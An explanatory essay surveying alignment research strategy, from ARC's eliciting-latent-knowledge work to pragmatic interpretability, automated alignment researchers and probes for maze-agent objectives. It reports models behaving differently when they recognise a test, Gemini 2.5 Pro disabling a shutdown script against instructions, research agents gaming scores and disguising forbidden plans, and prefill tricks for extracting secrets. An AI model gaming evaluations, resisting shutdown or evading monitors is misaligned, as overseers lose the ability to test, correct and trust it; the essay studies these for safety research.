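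Suppose, though, that the best description is entirely about atoms. It predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms people are made of, and it reads the training videos off the simulated computer that stores them. Now add a statement *h* about which arrangements of atoms amount to an injured person. This statement doesn't improve the predictions, so the sum stays the same. But a description that makes an extra claim is less probable than one that doesn't:

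score(*z* with *h*) − score(*z*) = log *P*(*h* | *z*) < 0

The search therefore leaves *h* out. People end up with a description that predicts every pixel but doesn't tell them whether anyone is hurt.

Christiano then noticed that this story is inconsistent. The simulated world would have to include the computer running the simulation, and no computer can simulate both itself and everything around it atom by atom. But he found a weaker version that avoids this problem. An AI could reason about much of the world roughly and still use concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or simple but alien. A statement connecting those concepts to what people care about would still lower the score without improving any prediction. He concluded that this could probably happen, and returned to repairing or replacing imitative generalization.

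Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments how Christiano decides that a story is good enough to reject an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. By that standard, anyone could reject any algorithm by saying that the AI does something terrible in a situation nobody considered. A story is informative only if it explains what the network learned and why training favoured it. But nobody can specify a whole world, so researchers have to judge how much detail is enough, and careful people could disagree.

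### When an assumption about the world may enter

When every algorithm fails and Christiano can't think of another, he works through the existing failure stories in more detail. Some may turn out to be inconsistent, as the story about atoms did. Others may lead him to add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and to throw out the stories that violate it.

His example is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which he had discussed in an earlier post. Under this assumption, people can gain influence over the future about as effectively as an unaligned AI with the same resources, because they can use the same strategies. Suppose unaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources, while people and the AIs that serve them control the rest. If people split their 99 percent into 99 equal parts and use each part the way the unaligned AIs use theirs, then by symmetry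 all 100 parts should have the same expected influence, so people should keep about 99 percent of the total.

Christiano's algorithms need an assumption like this because they only aim to make an aligned AI roughly as capable as an unaligned one. A critic could accept that the algorithms achieve this and still describe a scenario in which the unaligned AI wins by making the planet uninhabitable. The assumption rules out that scenario, but the two sides aren't really symmetrical, because people need clean air and food and machines don't. Studying a network's internals couldn't show whether the assumption holds, since it is about the surrounding world.

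Colognese listed his assumed capabilities first and then showed they would be sufficient. Christiano adds an assumption only after failing without it, so he knows which failure stories it excludes. If no reasonable assumption helps, he tries to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as a second kind of success.

### His odds, and three objections

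Christiano guessed in 2021 that there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story. People often told him this was impossible because any algorithm would surely fail under some conditions. He put the chance that it was possible at about 50 percent, but admitted that he based this largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that researchers usually either solve problems in theoretical computer science or learn why they can't. He also compared egregious misalignment to a malicious file that makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes when she unzips it, which good programmers should be able to prevent whatever they learn about compression.

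This comparison gives hope only to people who know how to write the safe program. In the same discussion, someone remarked that real bridges rarely collapse on the day they open, even though most conceivable designs would. A commenter replied that nobody can yet sketch a design for an aligned AI that would work.

Another objection is that the failure stories involve unrealistic networks, which simulate physics or derive conclusions from axioms. Christiano agrees that real networks won't be so simple, but expects powerful ones to take many similar steps. He doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning, and he knew of no alignment scheme that needed networks to be complicated. A bigger, messier network is more likely to contain some neurons that people can understand, but people are probably less likely to understand all of it, which matters for any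 scheme that has to find every dangerous objective. Researchers using his method could still waste time on a difficulty that never arises in real networks.

Some readers thought that only experiments could show whether an algorithm works. Christiano mostly agreed, and he expected applied work to outweigh theoretical work by orders of magnitude even with a good algorithm on paper. Theorists might show that alignment makes training more expensive by a bounded amount, but experimenters would have to measure whether the cost was 1.01 or 101 times as high. He also saw perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He therefore wanted both kinds of work to proceed at once.

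The method's vagueness is harder to fix. A computer scientist who claims that an algorithm is slow on a certain graph can write down the graph, but no one can write down a complete failure story. Christiano points out that early cryptographers also told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, and only later arrived at exact definitions. His programme tried to follow them by turning its best failure story into a problem that others could work on.

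### Eliciting latent knowledge

In each of the three failure stories, the AI's model of the world represents the tampering and people don't find out. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) isolates this difficulty. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan. Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks fine, although the model may represent the theft. ARC wants a way to train the system to report what it knows, and describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

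An obvious attempt is to train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions using the first network's activations. People label the cases where they are sure of the answer. Write *T*(*x*) for the true answer in situation *x* and *H*(*x*) for what a person would conclude. If people label only the cases they get right, then

*T*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every labelled *x*

and a reporter that gives *H* fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives *T*. The two reporters come apart only when the evidence misleads people, which is where nobody can supply the right label. A post on Astral Codex Ten describes the AI's choice between them as being for "inscrutable AI reasons". Mistaken labels make things worse, because they match *H* and not *T*.

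The ARC report analyses this attempt and several others as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker tries to construct a case where it works poorly. The builder can't assume that the network has a module for beliefs or that its concepts resemble human ones, because the breaker may choose a network without them. The problem does assume that the network has knowledge people could ask about. Other groups, including EleutherAI, have approached the problem by experimenting on trained models.

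### From answers to explanations

According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC introduced an approach called *mechanistic anomaly detection* in late 2022. Suppose developers can explain that the camera usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there and light from it reaches the lens. If a new plan also leads to a video of a diamond, but the usual explanation doesn't account for that video, a detector could raise an alarm without needing to translate the AI's concepts into human ones.

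The explanations would be *heuristic arguments*, which resemble proofs but can rely on unproved guesses, such as treating two quantities as independent. For example, mathematicians have a convincing heuristic argument that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but no proof. ARC hopes to build the explanation of a network automatically while the network trains. No human could read it, but other programs could use it to detect anomalies or to estimate the chance of a very rare catastrophe.

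David Matolcsi worked on this plan from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer thought it would succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he asks which facts researchers can take as given when they explain a network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events outside the network, so researchers have to take that connection as given. But they can't take as given that the model behaves well whenever people test it, because the model might be deceiving them. Matolcsi knew of no workable way to separate the two kinds of facts.

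He also worried that the explanation-finder might use up its compute on the wrong things. If a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two facts, the search might derive the theory of gravity and never get as far as a dangerous plan. ARC sometimes avoided this problem by assuming a catastrophe detector that was reliable but too slow to use on every action, such as a weaker, trusted AI that deliberated for a very long time. The programme had been trying to do without assumed capabilities of this kind, and this one also assumes that the weaker AI would stay trustworthy throughout. ARC mostly hoped to use the detector as an intermediate step and remove it later. Matolcsi wrote that most of ARC's theoretical work in his last six months there relied on it.

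His colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, while he gave it roughly zero. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool, another building the road in New York, and nobody knowing what would go between them.

### Predicting a network without running it

ARC has since replaced much of that plan. Its work now centres on the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture about estimating what a network does. The usual method, sampling, is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. The conjecture is that, for random networks of any given type, some *mechanistic* estimator does at least as well by analysing the network instead. Such an estimator can't rely on unseen cases resembling seen ones.

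ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, illustrates the difference with prime factors. Each whole number is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone wants the average value over the first *N* = 2³⁰ numbers and checks 1,000 of them at random. If these values add up to 40, sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the two values should be equally common and that one number's value gives no information about another's. It therefore uses zero for every unchecked number and gets 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the values really behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically around 1/√*N*, or 0.00003, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times closer.

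This matters for deception because if an AI behaves well in 1,000 samples, a sampler will predict that it will go on behaving well. A mechanistic estimator isn't allowed to extrapolate this way. But the estimator in the example relied on two guesses, and mathematicians have proved only that the two values are about equally common. ARC claims that whenever such a guess fails, there is a reason, which someone could supply to the estimator as advice. This is a version of the *no-coincidence principle*, the belief that surprising mathematical facts have explanations.

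ARC reports that the new approach has gone well on random networks. A post listed by ARC describes ARC's theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest its author had seen since 2022. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of network, more efficiently than sampling when the weights are random and the inputs are normally distributed. ARC and AIcrowd have also launched a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms.

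ARC has much less to report on trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find the structure in a network and turn it into advice, and says that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent little time on real-world data, and has mostly postponed work on anomaly detection because nobody has turned the idea into an exact conjecture.

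Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so a process like training could do both. He gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 percent. That figure isn't directly comparable with his 2021 estimate, which was for finding any strategy that looked sound on paper.

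### Where the assumptions went

ARC has mostly replaced its assumptions rather than eliminated them, but it did drop one that caused problems for the objective-detection proposal. Its method doesn't require a network to contain a goal that someone could read. In a reply under *Returning to ARC*, ARC explains that its tools would never report that a chess program wasn't trying to win some games. They would give a lower probability of winning in those games, which can be calculated without defining "trying" or "objective".

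The no-coincidence principle makes an assumption about mathematics rather than about the network. Matolcsi accepts that it might be true, but he gives the Hadamard conjecture, a claim about grids filled with +1 and −1, as an awkward example. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, yet ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it. The principle therefore more or less commits them to thinking that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed its explanation.

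In a 2026 reply under Matolcsi's post, a researcher who had returned to ARC described how its assumptions have shifted. ARC no longer allows an explanation of a pure computation to leave out any learned structure. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes to learn one explanation of about the same size, which an estimator can use to answer many different questions. With more computing time, the estimator could fill in unstructured details. ARC would not have to decide in advance which facts deserve attention, but it would need a far more complete explanation. The researcher acknowledges that the agenda now looks more ambitious and that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps.

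ARC also needs access to the whole training process. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If a network's weights could hide something that well, examining the finished network would not uncover it, so ARC plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it. Matolcsi points out that an AI company might build new systems on top of an old base model, in which case ARC would have missed the start of training.

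Researchers must also decide what the estimator should estimate. ARC suggests the probability that people would find something horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should jump when an AI starts trying to take over, unless no investigation could reveal the attempt. ARC concedes this exception and leaves it for later philosophical work. The exception is the problem of the thief and the picture again, which the new method hasn't solved.

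The easiest part of the programme to test is the bet that its methods can scale as well as training does. ARC says it will give up on a method that doesn't. It can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. It would count explaining AlgZoo, a set of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, as a huge milestone. Christiano thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

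## The case for working on pieces that can be tested now

ARC may need 6 to 12 months to find out that its programme is failing. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind aims to find out within two weeks whether a new line of work is promising, and drops it if it isn't.

Nanda and colleagues used to pursue the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability, trying to reverse-engineer whole networks into something people could understand. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they announced that this was no longer their main goal and that they were disappointed with the progress they and others had made. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of powerful AI and that they can gather evidence on using today's models. They still consider complete reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, but they don't think it is necessary for useful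 work.

Part of the case for small pieces is arithmetic. Suppose a scheme for safe AI needs five assumptions, and each has a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

A team that builds on all five assumptions at once will probably fail and may not learn why. If it tests them one at a time instead, it can expect three or four to hold, and it will find the false ones before anyone has built on them. If each true assumption also yields a tool that is useful by itself, most of the work will still be useful after the scheme fails.

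That "if" matters because Colognese's argument only works with a detector that misses no objectives. A detector that misses some would still help an auditor who otherwise has none.

### A test that stopped measuring alignment

The team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

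Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with *steering*, which means changing a network's activations while it runs. In the simplest version, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

*v* = *a*(test) − *a*(real)

The vector *v* roughly represents the concept "this is a test". When the researchers subtracted such a vector during the alignment tests, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

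The researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model. Their best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and it did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, an elaborate method for splitting activations into readable features. The technique assumed that the model represents being tested as a direction someone can subtract, but the researchers could check this by trying it. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used the case to argue for grounding interpretability research in objective tasks that connect to concrete safety goals.

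The vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misconduct rather than revealed it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened, but list it as something researchers must check.

### Choosing a task and knowing when to stop

The team can't experiment on the future systems it worries about, so it pairs a *North Star* with a *proxy task*. A North Star is a stepping stone towards making powerful AI go well, and a proxy task is an objective test on current models that should track progress towards it. The table gives examples from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, along with one way success at each proxy task could mislead.

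| North Star | Proxy task | How success could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently in tests | Suppress a current model's awareness of a test | The intervention changes something else as well |
| Identify hidden goals in powerful AI | Train a model to have a known goal and ask researchers who don't know it to find it | The researchers find the goal by searching the training documents |
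| Detect deception | Catch a model lying in ordinary use, for example about whether it faked a software test | The detector only notices open admissions such as "I should lie now" |

The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success would convince its members that they had got closer to the North Star. Their 2024 work on sparse autoencoders did badly by this standard, because they mostly measured how accurately the method reconstructed activations and couldn't say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do.

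Researchers can also add conditions that make a task more like the future problem. Nobody will be able to check all the outputs of a superhuman AI, so a team can forbid itself from reading a current model's outputs and let only a weaker model read them. When even the best available proxy for the future problem is poor, the team usually prefers to wait for models that provide a better one.

One commenter disagreed with its preference for studying natural behaviour over models deliberately trained to misbehave. An interrogator can sometimes extract a model's secrets by writing the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. This may work only because current models haven't been trained to resist it. A model deliberately taught about the trick could therefore be a better guide to future systems than one that hasn't been altered. A reply said that models trained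 to misbehave are acceptable for testing one narrow prediction, but that exploring them freely probably wouldn't teach anyone much.

For open-ended exploration, Nanda and colleagues set a time limit in advance and look for a proxy task at the end. The task has to show an effect that can be described without interpretability's own terms. For example, steering with a vector made from test-related prompts counts if it changes how often the model resorts to blackmail, but saying that some feature appears to represent awareness of being tested is not enough. If researchers can't find a suitable task after a serious attempt, they should stop, though Nanda and colleagues would allow one extension, also with a time limit. They are happy for people to spend another two weeks on a different approach to the same problem, so the rule mainly keeps researchers from getting attached to a method.

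These researchers also try the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

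A strict time limit can also stop good work. Lindsey's team spent a month or two on the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a language model is before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent that character. That finding let the researchers ask a measurable question, such as whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues admit that starting with a proxy task might have failed in this case. They think Lindsey's team can explore this openly because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make.

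### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most of the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks alignment researchers choose problems they can make progress on and neglect the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

His first explanation is selection. One newcomer spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Another spends the same months on AI debate, gets some small results, and receives more funding. If 100 people start on each problem, and 30 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second continue each year, then after three years about 3 people are still working on the harder problem and 51 on the easier one. These figures are only illustrative,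 but the result doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or depend on which problem matters more.

Wentworth's second explanation is psychological. A researcher notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check its work, and wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She can't see how to start, so she returns to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he thinks are more likely to see how to start.

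Nate Soares of MIRI made a related complaint in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022). He expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalise much more widely but its alignment does not. He thought this would probably break many of the system's existing alignment properties, and that most research plans neglected the problem. If he is right, researchers could choose a sensible task, measure it correctly and still learn little about the system that matters, because all their evidence would come from before the turn.

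There is a mathematical reason to worry about passing tests. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training could settle on the wrong solution even when the data favour the intended one. Let *u* be a simple but misaligned solution and *v* a complex, aligned one, with average losses ℓ and complexities λ. For Bayesian learning from *n* examples, the log-odds of *u* over *v* are approximately

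(λ(*v*) − λ(*u*)) log *n* − *n*(ℓ(*u*) − ℓ(*v*))

If *v*'s loss is 0.01 lower and its complexity is 10 higher, Bayesian learning favours the misaligned solution until *n* reaches about 9,100. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so this is a possible mechanism, not a forecast. It still gives researchers a reason to study what a network has learned as well as how it scores.

### Whether easy problems are the wrong ones

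Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on problems because they are tractable rather than because they matter most, though he allows that the selection process might sometimes favour the right problems. A later reviewer of his post argued that much of what he criticises is researchers correctly taking tractability into account. A researcher may do more good by moving from a problem with no known starting point to a slightly less important one. The reviewer also noted that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway, so alignment would have to be unusually healthy to satisfy Wentworth.

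Another weakness of the psychological explanation is that no argument a researcher makes for her own work can count against it, even a correct one. Wentworth expects people who have flinched from a hard problem to find a new excuse whenever someone refutes the old one, so any argument she makes can be treated as another excuse.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that asking how research will be useful within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, especially before developing them. Ngo wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people could recognise as a solution, if it succeeded, before relying on it.

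Rohin Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work. He thought that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could be what prevents a catastrophe, though people might not know this in advance. Partial safeguards can lower the risk, but knowing beforehand that a system is safe requires an argument that the safeguards are enough, which gives sufficiency claims back some of their appeal.

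Nanda and colleagues concede that their time limits may prevent some breakthroughs. They disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they want some of it to continue. They think the next researcher to join the field should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity already attracts plenty of people. They found it hard to say how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

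A North Star prevents drift only to the extent that the story connecting it to safety is sound. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment work at AI companies, argues that such stories are easy to invent because the future could go so many ways. It describes WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. One argument for treating this as alignment work was that a model might be more honest if it could look things up. According to the post, ChatGPT later reused much of WebGPT's code, and ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development. A proxy task for honesty might have shown a real improvement without giving anyone a reason to doubt the larger story that the project would make AI safer.

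### Measurements that rest on a false assumption

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number goes up. Normal science requires more interpretation, but experiments still provide rich feedback. He reserves "conceptual research" for questions where neither experiments nor formal methods help much. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, however much thinking it took, because people could check it with mathematics and observation.

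A commenter objected that experiments depend on conceptual work too, and gave an example from neuroscience. Neurons signal to each other by releasing chemicals into a narrow gap, and later reabsorb them. The commenter found two figures for how long reabsorption takes, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. As far as the commenter could tell, the shorter figure came from researchers who had measured how quickly the chemical left the gap and assumed that it was reabsorbed, when it probably just drifts out.

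Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements and keep getting the same two conflicting numbers. She might conclude that biology is messy and the answer depends on the method. To resolve the conflict, she would have to suspect that one experiment wasn't measuring what it was meant to measure.

Anthropic's 0 percent result had the same fault. Even if the tests had returned that number every time, they would still have measured the model's ability to recognise a test. But the case also supports Carlsmith's reply to the commenter that researchers can usually test a missing idea once somebody proposes it. Lindsey's team tested its suspicion by steering the model.

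The commenter wasn't satisfied, because an objection is much easier to check than the absence of one. People can look into a mistaken assumption that an AI reviewer points out in a paper, but if the reviewer finds nothing wrong, they can't tell whether the paper is sound or the reviewer missed something. Carlsmith answered that developers face much the same difficulty when they ask an AI for better network designs, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it there. He set aside AIs that deliberately withhold ideas, which would make the problem much harder.

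Another commenter thought the useful distinction was between progress that is easy to verify and progress that is hard to verify. Many people can't recognise a good idea from indirect evidence, but scientists can keep gathering more direct evidence until the doubters are convinced, as geologists did with plate tectonics. Philosophers can rarely do this. On this view, small experiments can settle an argument about an idea even when the idea didn't come from them.

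### Ten failures with scores

AI systems can now run many of these small experiments themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request).

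For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any score. A monitor then checked the code. The agents weren't allowed to use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

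A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. With 1 as a perfect score, the share of the safety gap that a method closed on one benchmark was

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the original model's score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

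The agents made progress on all ten faults, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For every fault, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also usually helped in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations.

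For comparison, 28 human researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20 percent. The difference between the best methods for deception was smaller, with Anthropic putting the agents' only 20 percent ahead of the humans'. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest.

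In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65 percent figure overstates what Sonnet 5 achieved, because it was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

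The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the accepted methods may have damaged abilities they didn't measure. The paper's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

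### What cheaper experiments change

An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training compute, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At these prices, it makes sense to split a problem into parts that can be scored and let machines try hundreds of solutions. But a bad split can waste the effort. When the study's agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise. They needed several independent measures of the same fault, which people had to choose first.

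Some parts will still take a lot of computing time to test. If each attempt takes 30 minutes of training, 150 attempts take 75 hours. If a fault appeared only after an AI had worked on a task for three days, 150 attempts would take 450 days of running time. Chen and colleagues worry that, for this reason, alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

The agents have nothing to optimise if nobody has learned to measure the fault. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new failures, or building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full test. Both might extend the method to failures that someone can recognise. Carlsmith hopes automated researchers will help less directly, by improving the techniques people use to evaluate AI work, so that harder questions eventually become easier to judge.

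Eliciting latent knowledge is a good example of what would still be missing, and Chen and colleagues mention it as the kind of problem they avoided. More attempts at raising a score wouldn't separate a truthful reporter from one that tells people what they would conclude anyway. Before an agent can start work, someone has to design cases where researchers know the truth but can hide it from whoever supplies the labels, much as Nanda's team suggests letting only a weaker model read the outputs.

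## How an assumed capability is broken into testable parts

Anyone who assumes that we can detect an AI's objectives is making at least six separate claims. The table below lists them, with a small network that guides a mouse through mazes to some object as the example. The tests are illustrations, and others would work too.

| Claim | A possible test | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
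| Existence: the network contains an objective | Predict its routes in new mazes from a single target, then from a list of local habits such as "turn right at a fork" | The habits predict the routes well and no single target does |
| Location: researchers can find where the objective is | Name the responsible activations in advance, then disable them | The mouse heads for its target as before |
| Reading: researchers can tell what the target is | Using only those activations, name the object before the mouse moves | The answers are no better than guesses |
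| Causation: the objective drives the behaviour | Change the activations so that they indicate a different place | The mouse goes to the original place anyway |
| Completeness: there is no other objective | Examine a network that someone has secretly trained to seek a second object in rare mazes | The tool reports only one object |
| Robustness: the objective stays readable in a system that hides it | Reward the network for reaching the gem, but penalise it whenever the tool reports "gem" | The tool stops reporting the gem while the mouse still seeks it |

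These claims need different amounts of evidence. One well-understood network is enough to show that researchers can sometimes read an objective. Completeness requires finding every objective in the network, so a single missed objective refutes it, and it can't be proven by successful searches, however many there are. Colognese's original argument depends on both completeness and robustness.

The claim that a network has an objective is the hardest to refute, because a search may find nothing only because the tool is too weak. A loose definition can also make the claim nearly trivial. Under the definition Colognese later adopted, even a thermostat has an objective, because it uses a stored temperature to decide whether to turn on the heating. With a definition that broad, it is more useful to ask whether the objective is distinct enough from the rest of the network for a tool to pick it out.

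### Jose's search for the part that changes

Arun Jose, who later worked with Colognese, had already tried to find a network's objective by experiment, as he described in *Trying to isolate objectives* in January 2023. He trained a small network on one reward until it seemed to have learned its environment, then retrained it on a different reward in the same environment. He expected the second round to change mainly the network's objective. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the network's weights before and after the second round, the difference *W*₂ − *W*₁ should then show where the objective is.

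This would work if the network worked out each action afresh from its knowledge and a stored goal. But training can also change the habits that produce actions directly, or how the network represents its surroundings. The difference between the weights mixed all these changes together.

Jose then tried subtracting the difference from the earlier weights:

*W*₁ − (*W*₂ − *W*₁) = 2*W*₁ − *W*₂

If reversing a change in the weights also reversed the change in the goal, this new network should act to minimise the second reward. The subtraction also damaged the network's other abilities, so he retrained it briefly on the first reward before checking. He saw no sign that it was avoiding the second reward, and realised he had assumed a simple linear relation between weights and goals.

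The experiment couldn't show that the network had no objective, because it also depended on assumptions about where an objective would be and how training would change it. Jose suggested training several copies on unrelated rewards and averaging the changes, hoping that everything except the change of objective would cancel out. He also admitted that he should have first asked what an objective was. A network might contain only a pointer to something in its environment, such as the reward signal, or a collection of habits that each apply in certain situations, and his method probably wouldn't have found either.

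One commenter thought that agents were unlikely to have a single objective. Another distinguished reading an objective from changing it. If someone is planning to get a banana, a brain scan might reveal the plan through the neurons she uses to think about bananas. But she wants the banana as part of some larger plan, so rewiring those neurons might not change her underlying goal. A tool could therefore pass the reading test and fail the causation test. A third commenter suggested that games such as chess would be better for experiments because they seem to require search. Researchers could use several sets of rules to vary the objective while keeping the rest of the task much the same.

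### Cheese, gem and mouse

In September 2023, Colognese and Jose tried again, this time starting with a definition. They defined an objective as the criterion by which an agent's internal machinery chooses its actions, then asked what properties such a criterion must have. It has to contain information about the target, or it couldn't distinguish actions that lead there from those that don't. In a changing environment, it will probably also need current information, such as where the cheese is in this particular maze. The machinery that selects actions also has to use this information.

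They acknowledged that these properties were weak. A network also needs information about where the walls are to choose a route, and the properties don't distinguish that information from the network's objective.

The researchers used mazes from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares and compared three networks with the same design: one that went to the cheese, one that went to the top-right corner, and an untrained one with random weights. They fitted linear probes to the activations at most of the layers. Some probes used a whole layer to predict an object's coordinates. Others used one position in a layer at a time to predict whether the object was there, and for these a score of 0.5 was no better than chance.

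Colognese and Jose had no method for finding the machinery that selects actions, so they guessed that it would be in the middle and later layers, because early layers usually process the image. Of the six claims, they assumed the one about location in order to test the one about reading.

The first experiment tested the prediction that later layers of the cheese-seeking network would give higher scores for the cheese's position than the same layers of the other two networks, which didn't need that information. The prediction held for both the middle and later layers. The untrained network still scored above 0.5, because even untrained layers pass on parts of the image. Without that comparison, someone could have mistaken leftover image data for part of an objective.

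In the second experiment, they gave the cheese-seeking network mazes that contained both cheese and a red gem. They again correctly predicted high scores for the cheese and the mouse, whose positions the network needs, and low scores for the gem. The gem was harder for the probes to detect than the cheese even in the original image, which might help explain its low scores, but the mouse was harder still, and the later layers tracked it well. The cheese-seeking network seemed to track the gem only about as well as the untrained network did, which suggests that it wasn't using the gem's position.

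They then turned these results into a simple detector. They let the network take one step in each of 1,500 mazes, recorded its activations, and compared the scores for the cheese and the gem. A higher score for the gem would mean that the network had the wrong goal and that the overseer should shut it down. The cheese scored higher, so this network passed. The method also worked to some extent when they replaced the gem with a yellow star.

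The detector has serious limits, which Colognese and Jose themselves describe. A network has to represent the cheese's location whether it seeks the cheese or avoids it, so the scores can't be used to distinguish the two goals. The overseer also needs a list of candidate goals, because someone has to choose what each probe should detect. For a maze, the list might contain three objects, but nobody has such a list for a powerful AI.

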